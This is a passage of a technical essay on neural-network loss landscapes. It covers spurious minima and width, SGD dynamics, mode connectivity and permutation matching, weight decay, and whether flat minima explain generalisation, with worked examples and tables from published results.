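|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09% | 27.52% | 29.05% | 18.94% | 7.55% |
| 18 | 59.29% | 0.00% | 2.10% | 10.83% | 8.99% |
| 19 | 99.63% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.31% | 0% |

Adding one unit eliminates the minima with a single reversed unit but not those with two or more. The remaining minima are new arrangements that exist only in the wider network, not old minima with an idle unit added, so analysing what happens to the old minima would miss them. With two extra units, training almost never ends in a bad local minimum. The paper's comparison of optimisers gives different success rates for plain gradient descent (64.18% with 18 units and 77.50% with 19), so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

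Extra width doesn't always remove bad local minima. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with two inputs and three hidden units, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, for which every student with three or more hidden units has a spurious minimum. They also proved that giving both networks a direct linear connection from input to output removes all spurious minima with non-negative output weights, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a plane and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. A ReLU is the sum of an even part and a linear part, max(z, 0) = |z|/2 + z/2, and the connection can take over the linear part. A computer has checked the proofs, but they don't show how often training would reach these minima.

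### What happens when a unit is copied

Copying a hidden unit shows why width removes some minima and keeps others. Take a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v, and replace it with two copies whose outgoing weights are λv and (1 − λ)v. The network computes the same function for every λ, so one critical point becomes a whole line of them. Now move the copies' incoming weights apart, by (1 − λ)δ and −λδ. The first-order effects cancel, and for a smooth activation σ and the loss ½Σeᵢ² the second-order change is λ(1 − λ)c(δ), where

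c(δ) = ½ v Σᵢ eᵢ σ″(w·xᵢ)(δ·xᵢ)²

If c is positive in every direction, the loss rises when λ is between 0 and 1 and falls when λ is outside that range, so the line contains both minima and saddles. If c is positive in some directions and negative in others, every point on the line is a saddle. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) prove a general version for any number of copies in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, and show that copying a unit at a saddle gives only saddles.

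Even when the minima survive, the wider network has a path out of them. The loss is constant along the line, so one can change λ without increasing the loss until the point becomes a saddle, then descend. However, the gradient along the line is zero, so gradient descent does not move in that direction. Training can therefore get stuck even on a loss surface where every bad minimum has a path out.

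### Poggio and Cooper's claim about SGD

Poggio and Cooper (2020) later argued in *Loss landscape* that SGD avoids many of the points where full-batch descent stops. They consider an overparametrised network that can fit all its data, with the squared loss Σeᵢ². Full-batch descent stops wherever Σeᵢ∇eᵢ = 0, including points where the individual terms are non-zero but cancel. SGD with one example per step uses a single term at a time, so at such a point its next step will generally move the weights. It can stop only where every term is zero. These points include all the global minima, because every eᵢ is zero there.

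This is correct as a statement about stopping, but SGD can keep moving without getting anywhere. Suppose a network has one weight w and two examples, whose losses are (w + 1)² and (w − 1)² for w between −2 and 2, and both fall to zero at w = 10. Full-batch descent started nearby stops at the spurious minimum w = 0, where the gradients are 2 and −2. An SGD step of size η gives

w ← (1 − 2η)w ± 2η

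If the weight starts between −1 and 1 and η is below ½, it stays there forever, because each step moves it only part of the way towards −1 or 1. With η = 0.01, it wanders about 0.1 from the minimum and never reaches the solution at 10. If the trap ended at ±0.5 instead, SGD with η = 0.1 would typically wander about 0.33 from the centre and would soon escape. The claim leaves out that escape depends on the size of SGD's steps relative to the trap.

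SGD loses this advantage when its steps are very small. *Convergence of SGD for Training Neural Networks with Sliced Wasserstein Losses* proves, for one family of losses, that SGD with very small steps follows the full-batch path, which leads to critical points of the full loss. In the teacher-student problem, Huang and colleagues find that SGD with small steps ends in the same spurious minima as gradient flow.

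There are also bad points where every term is zero. A ReLU network without biases can fit some examples while no unit in its last hidden layer responds to the rest. The output and its gradient are then zero on those remaining examples, so neither method moves. Poggio and Cooper classify these points as degenerate local minima. They concede that this argument needs exact ReLUs while their results on degeneracy need smooth ones, which they call "a possibly fatal weakness in some of our arguments".

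The claim isn't needed to explain Liao and Poggio's observation either, since their full-batch runs reached zero training error without SGD. SGD has a clear advantage in computation. According to *Fit without fear* (2021), its noise fades as the network fits every example, so it converges exponentially fast without reducing the step size. For instance, with a million training examples and a critical batch size of 10, a step on 10 examples is about as useful as a full-batch step and takes 100,000 times less computation.

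### Good landscapes with targets that are hard to learn

A landscape can be free of bad minima and still be very hard to descend. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which extend linear networks by letting each node multiply the signals from several branches. These networks can compute parity, meaning whether the number of 1s among some input bits is odd. For 64 bits, 63 nodes with eight weights each are enough.

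Furman and colleagues prove that, for any target such a network can represent, every local minimum is global if its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. Gradient flow preserves this condition if the starting point satisfies it. From any other point that is not a global minimum, some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising. Yet the same networks can represent targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. Michael Kearns proved that no method relying on approximate averages over the data can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits. Full-batch gradient descent is such a method.

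The difficulty may come from extremely flat saddles. For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues identify a saddle where moving a small distance d lowers the loss by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits and d = 0.1, this bound is a constant times 10⁻³³. The three-weight network has a milder version of the problem, with a gain proportional to d³. Furman and colleagues have not proved that these saddles make parity hard. Even so, the absence of bad minima can't explain why training succeeds on real tasks, because the theorem holds equally for tasks on which training fails.

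### Random labels are easy to fit too

Liao and Poggio's observation is probably typical of the large networks that people use, although bad local minima, which they did not find, can exist. This helps explain how training reaches zero loss, but not why the trained network predicts well on new data, since networks fit random labels almost as easily. The theory gives no reason to expect random labels to be much harder to fit, because the spin-glass formula does not include the labels, and in the proofs for very wide networks they affect the size of the starting errors but not the condition on G.

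In the teacher-student results, the loss is the average error over all possible inputs, which amounts to training on unlimited data. A student that reaches the global minimum in this setting predicts perfectly, but this doesn't show that a network that fits a finite training set will predict well on new inputs.

With limited data, a network can fit its training set without generalising, and parity is an extreme case. A wide enough network will reach zero training loss on data labelled by the parity of an unknown subset of many bits, since the convergence proofs allow any labels. If gradient descent is limited in the way Kearns's theorem assumes, the trained network will do little better than guessing on new inputs.

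## Whether the minima are separate or connected

Training usually reaches zero loss, but two runs almost never end at the same weights. In Liao and Poggio's basin model, different runs can end on the flat floors of different basins, and every path between those floors passes through higher loss. Later work suggests instead that the solutions training finds belong to one connected region of low loss, so any two of them can be joined by a path, possibly curved, along which the loss stays low.

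Liao and Poggio's averaging test can't show whether the minima are separate or connected, because it checks only the straight line between two networks. Proving that they are separate would require ruling out every low-loss path between them, while finding one such path would be enough to show that they are connected.

### Two hidden units, then three

A small ReLU network can have two minima with a point of higher loss midway between them. Suppose the network f(x) = v₁max(w₁x, 0) + v₂max(w₂x, 0) is trained on x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. A unit with positive w is active only on the first example and a unit with negative w only on the second, so the network needs one of each to fit both. One solution is w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1. Swapping the two units gives another solution that computes the same function. The average of the two solutions has all its weights at zero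 and a loss of 1.

Any path from the first solution to the second takes w₁ from 1 to −1, so w₁ is zero at some point. There the first unit outputs zero and the second can fit only one example, so the loss is at least ½. A path that first lowers v₁ to zero never exceeds this loss, so the lowest barrier between the solutions is ½, half the height of the barrier along the straight line.

Adding a third unit removes the loss barrier. It starts with w₃ = 1 and v₃ = 0, so it contributes nothing to the output. Raising v₃ to 1 while lowering v₁ to 0 at the same rate leaves the output unchanged. Since v₁ is now 0, w₁ can move to −1 without affecting the output. The first unit can then replace the second in the same way, after which w₂ can move to 1 and the second unit can replace the third. The loss stays at zero throughout.

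Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, prove that the global minima of a two-layer ReLU network with a scalar input form exactly two separate pieces when the network has two hidden units, and a single connected piece when it has three or more. The proof covers any number of examples on both sides of zero.

### Cooper's theorem

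*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves much of what the Bezout argument only suggested. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, the squared loss, distinct inputs, one output per example and K > N. The zero-loss set is then either empty or a smooth surface of dimension K − N, though this may require an arbitrarily small change to the data.

By the implicit function theorem, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension K − N near any solution where the N output gradients are linearly independent. Cooper uses Sard's theorem to show that independence fails only for exceptional targets, so a tiny shift of the targets makes the gradients independent at every solution. For example, the network abx with input 1 and target 0 has the two axes of the (a, b) plane as its solutions. They cross at the origin, where the output gradient is zero. With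 a target of 0.001 instead, the solutions form a smooth hyperbola.

Cooper's proof that solutions exist requires the last hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. It also requires a smooth activation that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The function x·e^(−1/x), set to zero for x ≤ 0, qualifies, but tanh does not, and neither does ReLU, which is not smooth. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects solutions to exist at much smaller widths.

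Unlike the Bezout argument, the theorem doesn't need polynomials or complex numbers, so it describes real weights directly. It also gives the exact dimension, not just a minimum, and proves that solutions exist for wide networks, which Poggio and Liao had to assume. With several outputs per example, the dimension becomes K minus the total number of outputs across all examples. That number is negative for Liao and Poggio's ten-output CIFAR-10 network, so almost no choice of target scores has an exact solution.

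The theorem does not determine how many connected pieces the surface has. The two axes form one connected set, but the hyperbola that replaces them has two branches, so an arbitrarily small change to the data can split a connected set of minima in two. The loss barrier between the branches is only one millionth high, and for training the height of a barrier matters more than the number of pieces.

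### The curvature of the floor

Cooper also makes the earlier count of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues exact. Where the N gradients are linearly independent, N eigenvalues are positive and K − N are zero.

The spectra measured in trained networks are much more lopsided, with the few large eigenvalues and near-zero bulk mentioned in the first section. Huang and Deng add that the bulk has heavier tails than the usual random-matrix formula predicts, and that SGD tends to move along the few steep directions. Cooper also cites measurements with a small number of slightly negative eigenvalues. These can't occur at exactly zero loss, so those networks had not quite reached it.

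A simplified calculation shows how this shape can arise. Suppose the output gradient for each image is the sum of a part shared by its whole class and a part of its own, each of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular. With 50,000 images in ten equal classes, the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 0.20004 and 49,990 of 0.00004. The ten are larger because the shared parts add up over the 5,000 images in a class, while each individual part counts once. The loss therefore curves about 5,000 times as much in the ten steep directions as in the other positively curved directions, where the curvature would be hard to distinguish from zero in a measurement.

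Curvature is local, so neither result helps to decide whether the minima are separate or connected. In the network abx with target 1, the minima (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same Hessian eigenvalues, 0 and 4, but every path between them passes through a loss of at least 1.

### Nguyen's theorem

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) gives conditions under which no loss barriers separate the minima. It proves that, for every loss level α, the set of weight settings with loss at most α is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2N units, where N is the number of training examples, and the later layers get steadily narrower. The loss can be any convex function of the outputs, including the squared loss and cross-entropy. The activation must be strictly increasing and able to take every real value, like the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead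 of setting them to zero. For ordinary ReLUs, the theorem requires at least 2N units in every hidden layer.

Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, reduced the requirement for leaky-ReLU-type networks from 2N to N + 1 units. The proof generalises the three-unit example. Each unit's outputs on the training data form a list of N numbers, and among N + 1 such lists at least one is a linear combination of the others. The other units' outgoing weights can therefore be adjusted to replace that unit's contribution, after which its incoming weights can change freely without affecting the loss. Repeating this makes the first layer of one network identical to that of the other, and a separate argument connects the remaining layers.

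If a zero-loss solution exists, setting α = 0 shows that paths of exactly zero loss connect all such solutions. The theorem makes no assumption about the labels, so it also covers random labels and solutions deliberately trained to misclassify new data. In a network this wide, zero-loss paths therefore connect solutions that generalise well to ones that don't, so separate basins cannot explain generalisation. An explanation would have to show why training stops in one part of the connected region and not another.

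Few real networks are this wide. For CIFAR-10, the first layer would need 50,001 units with 3,072 incoming weights each, or about 154 million weights, around 3,000 per training example. Nguyen also proved that a two-layer network with N or fewer units can have disconnected minima. This counterexample requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, so with ten classes it covers only networks with ten hidden units or fewer. For widths between ten and 50,000 units, neither result applies, and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

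Nguyen also notes that connectedness, like the absence of bad minima, doesn't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds.

### Curved paths between trained networks

Two groups searched for low paths in 2018, independently of each other. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two copies of a network from different random starts and kept both fixed. They then introduced a third weight setting θ as the bend in a path from one network to the other. In the simplest version the path is two straight pieces that meet at θ. In another it is a smooth curve:

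φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the trained networks and t runs from 0 to 1. At each step they picked a random t, computed the loss of the network at φ(t), and moved θ downhill. Training the path is therefore much like training one more network, except that the loss has to be low along the whole curve.

The table shows the highest training loss at the trained networks, on the straight line and on the smooth curve. The loss includes a small penalty on the weights.

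| Network and data | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.569 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the worst network on the straight line between the two trained networks has 90% training error, the same as guessing. The worst on the curve joining them has 0.02%, and the curve is only about 1.5 times as long as the line. Testing only the average of the two trained networks would have suggested that a high barrier separates them, even though the curve avoids it.

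Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry for finding the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. They placed a chain of points along the straight line between two trained networks and moved each point downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points could not slide back to the ends. Where the loss between two neighbours was too high, they inserted more points. For each architecture they connected ten networks, which made partly different mistakes on the test images.

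The paths were low but not perfectly flat. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the trained networks and 0.0046 at the highest point of the path. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.043 to 0.298, and test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. For comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The highest losses on the paths are upper limits on the height of any wall, since a better search might find a lower path. Deeper and wider networks generally had lower walls relative to the loss of an untrained network. Draxler and colleagues explain this by the same sort of handover between units as in the three-unit example.

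The low-loss paths between minima are part of larger low-loss regions with several dimensions. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found that these regions connect many independently trained networks.

The networks along a path differ by more than rescaling. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of 50 networks on one ResNet-164 path and got 21.03% test error on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.0% from combining only the two ends. The networks can also differ in how well they generalise. On a two-piece path between Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, training error was zero everywhere, but test error reached 10.38%, against about 4.5% at the ends. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, use this variety in a sampler that sends a simulated particle out from a trained network and lets friction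 bring it to rest at another minimum. The resulting networks fit the training points but disagree elsewhere.

These experiments connect solutions that ordinary training finds, so they can't rule out isolated minima in regions that training rarely reaches. For the solutions training does find, they are strong evidence against the basin model, under which searches for connecting paths should have failed.

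### Copies of the same function

Some of the ridges between trained networks exist only because the hidden units have no natural order. Exchanging two units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 64 hidden units can be ordered in 64 factorial ways, about 10^89, so every solution has that many copies at different points in weight space. With several layers, the counts multiply, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a total of 10^55,109 for ResNet-50.

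As in the two-unit example, averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself can produce a network that performs badly. Nothing makes two independent training runs put similar units in the same positions, so averaging the resulting networks can also give a bad one, even if they have learned nearly the same thing.

Reordering hidden units can also connect solutions that would otherwise be separate. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows this for linear networks whose weight matrices are square and invertible. With two layers, the zero-loss solutions form two groups, according to whether the determinant of the first weight matrix is positive or negative. A path between the groups would have to pass through a determinant of zero, where the network can't fit the data. Swapping two hidden units reverses the determinant's sign, so any solution can be connected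 to a reordered copy of any other. The network abx has only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to swap and its two branches remain separate.

### Matching the units

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that permutation symmetry accounts for essentially all of the ridges. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, one can reorder the units of most SGD solutions so that the straight line between any two has no barrier. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its ends.

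They first measured barriers in training error without reordering. On CIFAR-10 the barrier was 0.49 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and 0.90, the error rate of random guessing, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In shallow networks the barrier rose with width until the network could just fit the data and then fell, a pattern similar to double descent. The barrier also rose sharply with depth.

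Nobody can try all 10^89 orderings, so much of their evidence for the conjecture is indirect. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. If separate runs differ only in the order of their units, the two kinds of barrier should be equal. They found that the two were similar across more than 3,000 networks. They also proved the conjecture for a wide network with one hidden layer, but only at its random starting weights.

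Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three ways of matching one network's units to another's. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the training images. The second reorders one network's units, one layer at a time, to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. It needs no data and takes seconds to minutes. The third learns the ordering by gradient descent and is the most accurate but by far the slowest.

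After matching, the barrier disappeared on MNIST and, for sufficiently widened ResNet-20 networks, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell by 67%. The method failed for networks of ordinary width and early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions, of a kind SGD doesn't find, that no reordering can connect by a straight line of low loss. So whether solutions can be connected this way depends on how the networks were trained as well as on the architecture. Failing to find a good ordering is weak evidence that none exists, since there are far too many orderings to check.

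Matching two networks also doesn't establish a single basin, because reordered versions of B and C may each have a low-loss straight line to A without having one to each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this pairwise property from stronger ones. In the formal version of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture, a single reordering of A connects it to both B and C as they stand. Two straight segments meeting at the reordered A would then join B and C without reordering either. Garipov and colleagues' simplest path has the same shape, though their experiments don't show that its bend is a reordered network.

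Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer ReLU students learning from a teacher network. They found that the barrier that remains after matching follows a double-descent curve as the student gets wider, rather than falling steadily.

### Width without matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that wide networks may not need matching at all. Width had seemed to help because it gives matching more orderings to choose from, but they averaged independently trained networks without reordering anything. The average lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, and 2.7 with ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width. With matching it lost 7.0 and 5.1, although the results varied a lot between runs. Widening a convolutional network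 32 times multiplies its weights by roughly 1,000, so these networks are unusually large for the task.

Their explanation is that one set of weights can hold two wide networks without the two interfering. Each network uses only a few of the many directions available in a layer, and the two sets barely overlap, so each network's signal passes through its own weights and is almost unaffected by the other's. The averaged network then behaves like both networks running side by side.

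Signals shrink in the averaged network because averaging halves each network's weights in every layer. With four layers, the output is one sixteenth of the sum of the two original outputs, or one eighth of their average. Suppose both networks give the correct one of ten classes a score 10 higher than each of the others, so that their cross-entropy loss is about 0.0004. The averaged network still classifies the example correctly, but its lead is 1.25 and its loss is about 1.27. Multiplying its outputs by 8 restores the lead to 10, which is why Ito and colleagues rescale the outputs before they measure the loss. A path that gradually enlarges the last layer's weights towards the middle would avoid the ridge in the same way.

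### Weight penalties

Weight decay appears to matter for these straight lines. When Ito and colleagues weakened it, the weight matrices had higher rank, the two networks began to interfere with each other, and averaging stopped working even in wide networks.

Weight decay has little effect on whether the minima are connected, at least in the one case that researchers have solved exactly. Eshima and Yamada added a penalty on the squared weights to their one-input ReLU networks. Every unit in use must then have incoming and outgoing weights of equal size, since unequal weights would compute the same function with a larger penalty. With two hidden units, the global minima shrink from two surfaces to two isolated points, one for each order of the units. With three, they form a single closed loop. At six points on the loop, one unit is idle, and these points are the six orderings of the same network.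 Between neighbouring points, two units together compute what one unit computed before, and the contribution shifts gradually from one to the other.

The penalty has a much larger effect on the dimension of the minima. For m hidden units, the dimension is 2m − 2 without the penalty and m − 2 with it, so for 1,000 units it drops from 1,998 to 998. The penalty also makes the minima bounded, whereas without it they extend to infinity. If the penalty is too strong for the scale of the network's output, the only global minimum is the network with all weights at zero. In Eshima and Yamada's experiments, SGD collapsed to that solution, but Adam did not.

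The geometry can be more complicated with several input values. Eshima and Yamada cite a 2025 result by Kim and colleagues showing that penalised networks do not always follow this simple pattern, so networks trained on images may not have a similar loop.

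## Whether flatness causes good generalisation

If the solutions that training finds belong to one connected region, an explanation of generalisation must identify how the parts of that region that generalise well differ from those that don't. Flatness is the oldest candidate, but it has a problem, as seen earlier in the two-weight network f(x) = abx. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, yet their largest curvatures are 4 and 200.02.

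*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general objection. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights by a positive α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function. This divides the second derivatives of the loss for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second by α². With α = 0.01, a curvature of 1 in the first layer becomes 10,000. Every minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent, and in deep networks the same rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once.

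Other definitions of flatness fail too. One defines sharpness as the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Shrinking the first layer to length ε puts a network whose first layer is all zeros within that distance, and such a network gives the same output for every input. Another defines flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region around the minimum. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every non-trivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it can't be used to rank them.

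Flatness also depends on how we parametrise the weights. The loss (w − 1)² has curvature 2 at its minimum. If we write w as u³ and train u instead, the curvature at the same solution is 18.

The objection proves that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that training ends at such rescaled settings, so flatness could still predict test accuracy among the networks people actually train. The description-length argument for flat minima also still holds in the two-weight case. At (10, 0.1), a can vary ten times as far as at (1, 1) and b a tenth as far, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box has the same area and describing the network takes the same number of bits. The largest curvature reflects only the narrow side of the box.

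### Measures adapted to the weights

One reply is to measure each movement of a weight relative to the weight's own size. Adaptive sharpness, from *ASAM* (2021), is in one version the largest rise in training loss when no weight changes by more than a fraction ρ of itself:

S(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|

With ρ = 0.1, both weights of the two-weight network can grow by 10%, which raises ab from 1 to 1.21 and the loss to 0.044 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). If every weight could instead move by a fixed 0.1, the highest loss would be 0.044 at (1, 1) and 1.04 at (10, 0.1).

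Another version scales the movements by the norm of the weights in a layer or filter. This cancels the rescaling of a whole layer, but a common factor for the layer doesn't cancel the rescaling of a single unit. The weight-by-weight version cancels the rescaling of single units, but it never moves a weight that is exactly zero, however steeply the loss would rise if that weight moved. Neither version is invariant under a general change of coordinates, since a 10% change in u is a 33% change in u³.

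Sharpness also depends on the scale of the outputs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights of its last layer lowers both the cross-entropy and the sharpness without changing any predicted class. In a two-class model with a single weight, cutting the weight by 10% raises the loss by 0.0043 if the score is 5, but by only 0.00008 if the score is 10. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measures sharpness after dividing the outputs by their spread across the classes.

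They also showed that the right measure of flatness depends on the data, using a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Under simplifying assumptions and with suitably scaled perturbations, the average rise in loss depends on the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case rise depends on the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (1, 1, 1, 1) on average (2 against 4) but sharper in the worst case (2 against 1). The average is the better guide to generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and the worst case is better if they all matter about equally.

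To check this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a task where few inputs mattered. They compared each measure with test error using the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and about 0 if the measure orders the models at random. The average measure reached about 0.8, so it ordered about 90% of the pairs correctly. For a network trained on photographs, nobody knows which measure suits the data.

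### Small and large batches

Much of the interest in flatness comes from experiments on batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained each of six networks from five starting points, both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss when each weight w moves by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1), expressed as a percentage of one plus the original loss. TIMIT, in the table, is a set of speech recordings.

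| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
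| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% throughout, so the runs differed mainly in which solution they found. The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate on test data in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues thought this was because noise pushes small-batch training out of sharp basins, much as the Langevin argument predicts.

The size of the accuracy loss doesn't match the sharpness well, though. The deep CIFAR-10 network had the sharpest large-batch solutions but lost only 2 points of accuracy, while the deep CIFAR-100 network lost 5.3 points with less than half the sharpness. Keskar and colleagues also tried remedies such as data augmentation and adversarial training, which narrowed the accuracy gap, but the solutions remained relatively sharp.

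For a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger batch reduces the number of training steps as well as the noise. On CIFAR-10, one pass takes 195 steps with a batch of 256 and 10 with a batch of 5,000. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry traced the generalisation gap between small and large batches to the smaller number of steps and closed it by training for longer. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), also describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size after a gradual warm-up and lost no accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images. Networks trained with large batches therefore don't have to generalise badly, but these results don't show whether the better recipes worked by finding flatter minima.

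### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A more direct test is to train for flatness and see whether predictions improve. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, did this with a method known as SAM. Instead of minimising L(w), it tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of w. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random batch and compute its gradient g at the current weights w.
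2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖. This is approximately the worst point nearby.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the new gradient.

SAM needs two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues let the networks without it train for up to twice as many epochs on CIFAR. The table shows test errors. The ImageNet figures are the best from runs of 100, 200 and 400 epochs.

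| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet with heavy regularisation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

SAM's gains were largest with noisy labels. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, ordinary training reached 68.8% test accuracy and SAM reached 93.4%. SAM also found flatter minima, as intended. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

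This is better evidence than a correlation, because Foret and colleagues changed the training objective and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. But it doesn't establish that lower curvature caused the improvement. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps a² − b² constant, whereas SAM's uphill step makes each update shrink it slightly. The weights therefore drift from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), which lowers the curvature fiftyfold without changing any prediction. Where SAM improves predictions, it must also be changing the function.

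Two results in the paper also fit poorly with the idea that flatness of the training loss causes good generalisation. Foret and colleagues got better test accuracy when they computed the uphill step separately for small groups of examples than for large ones, although their theorem is about the loss on the whole training set. The results also got worse when they made the gradient more exact by including the second-order terms that step 4 leaves out.

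Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularised image classifiers, including some trained with SAM, often ended in sharper minima than unregularised ones, yet could generalise better. On this view, sharpness depends on the function the network has learned and is not a defect in itself.

### Comparisons of many networks

Batch size and SAM are only two ways to get flatter minima. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. They aimed to stop every network at a training loss of 0.01, then compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

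The table shows some of the rank correlations. In the middle columns, only the named setting varies. The path norm combines the weights along every route through the network, and the spectral bound multiplies the largest singular values of the layers. The last row ranks networks by the setting alone, for example by assuming that a higher learning rate improves generalisation.

| Measure | Batch size | Learning rate | Dropout | Weight decay | All networks |
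|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adapted to the weights | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.741 | 0.484 |
| Sharpness, not adapted | 0.542 | 0.716 | −0.359 | 0.591 | 0.400 |
| Path norm | 0.252 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.338 | 0.373 |
| Spectral bound | −0.262 | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.073 | −0.537 |
| The setting itself | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.969 | 0.735 | – |

Sharpness measures did best overall. A correlation of 0.484 means that the adapted version put 74% of all pairs in the right order. The spectral bound, which comes from learning theory, was worse than guessing. But the last row weakens the case for sharpness as a cause. The learning rate alone orders the networks almost as well as sharpness does, and the batch size alone does better. A high learning rate might make minima flatter and separately improve generalisation. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by calculating how much a measure still revealed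 about generalisation when up to two of the settings were already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, adapted sharpness scored 0.054 in the worst case, against 0.024 for the path norm.

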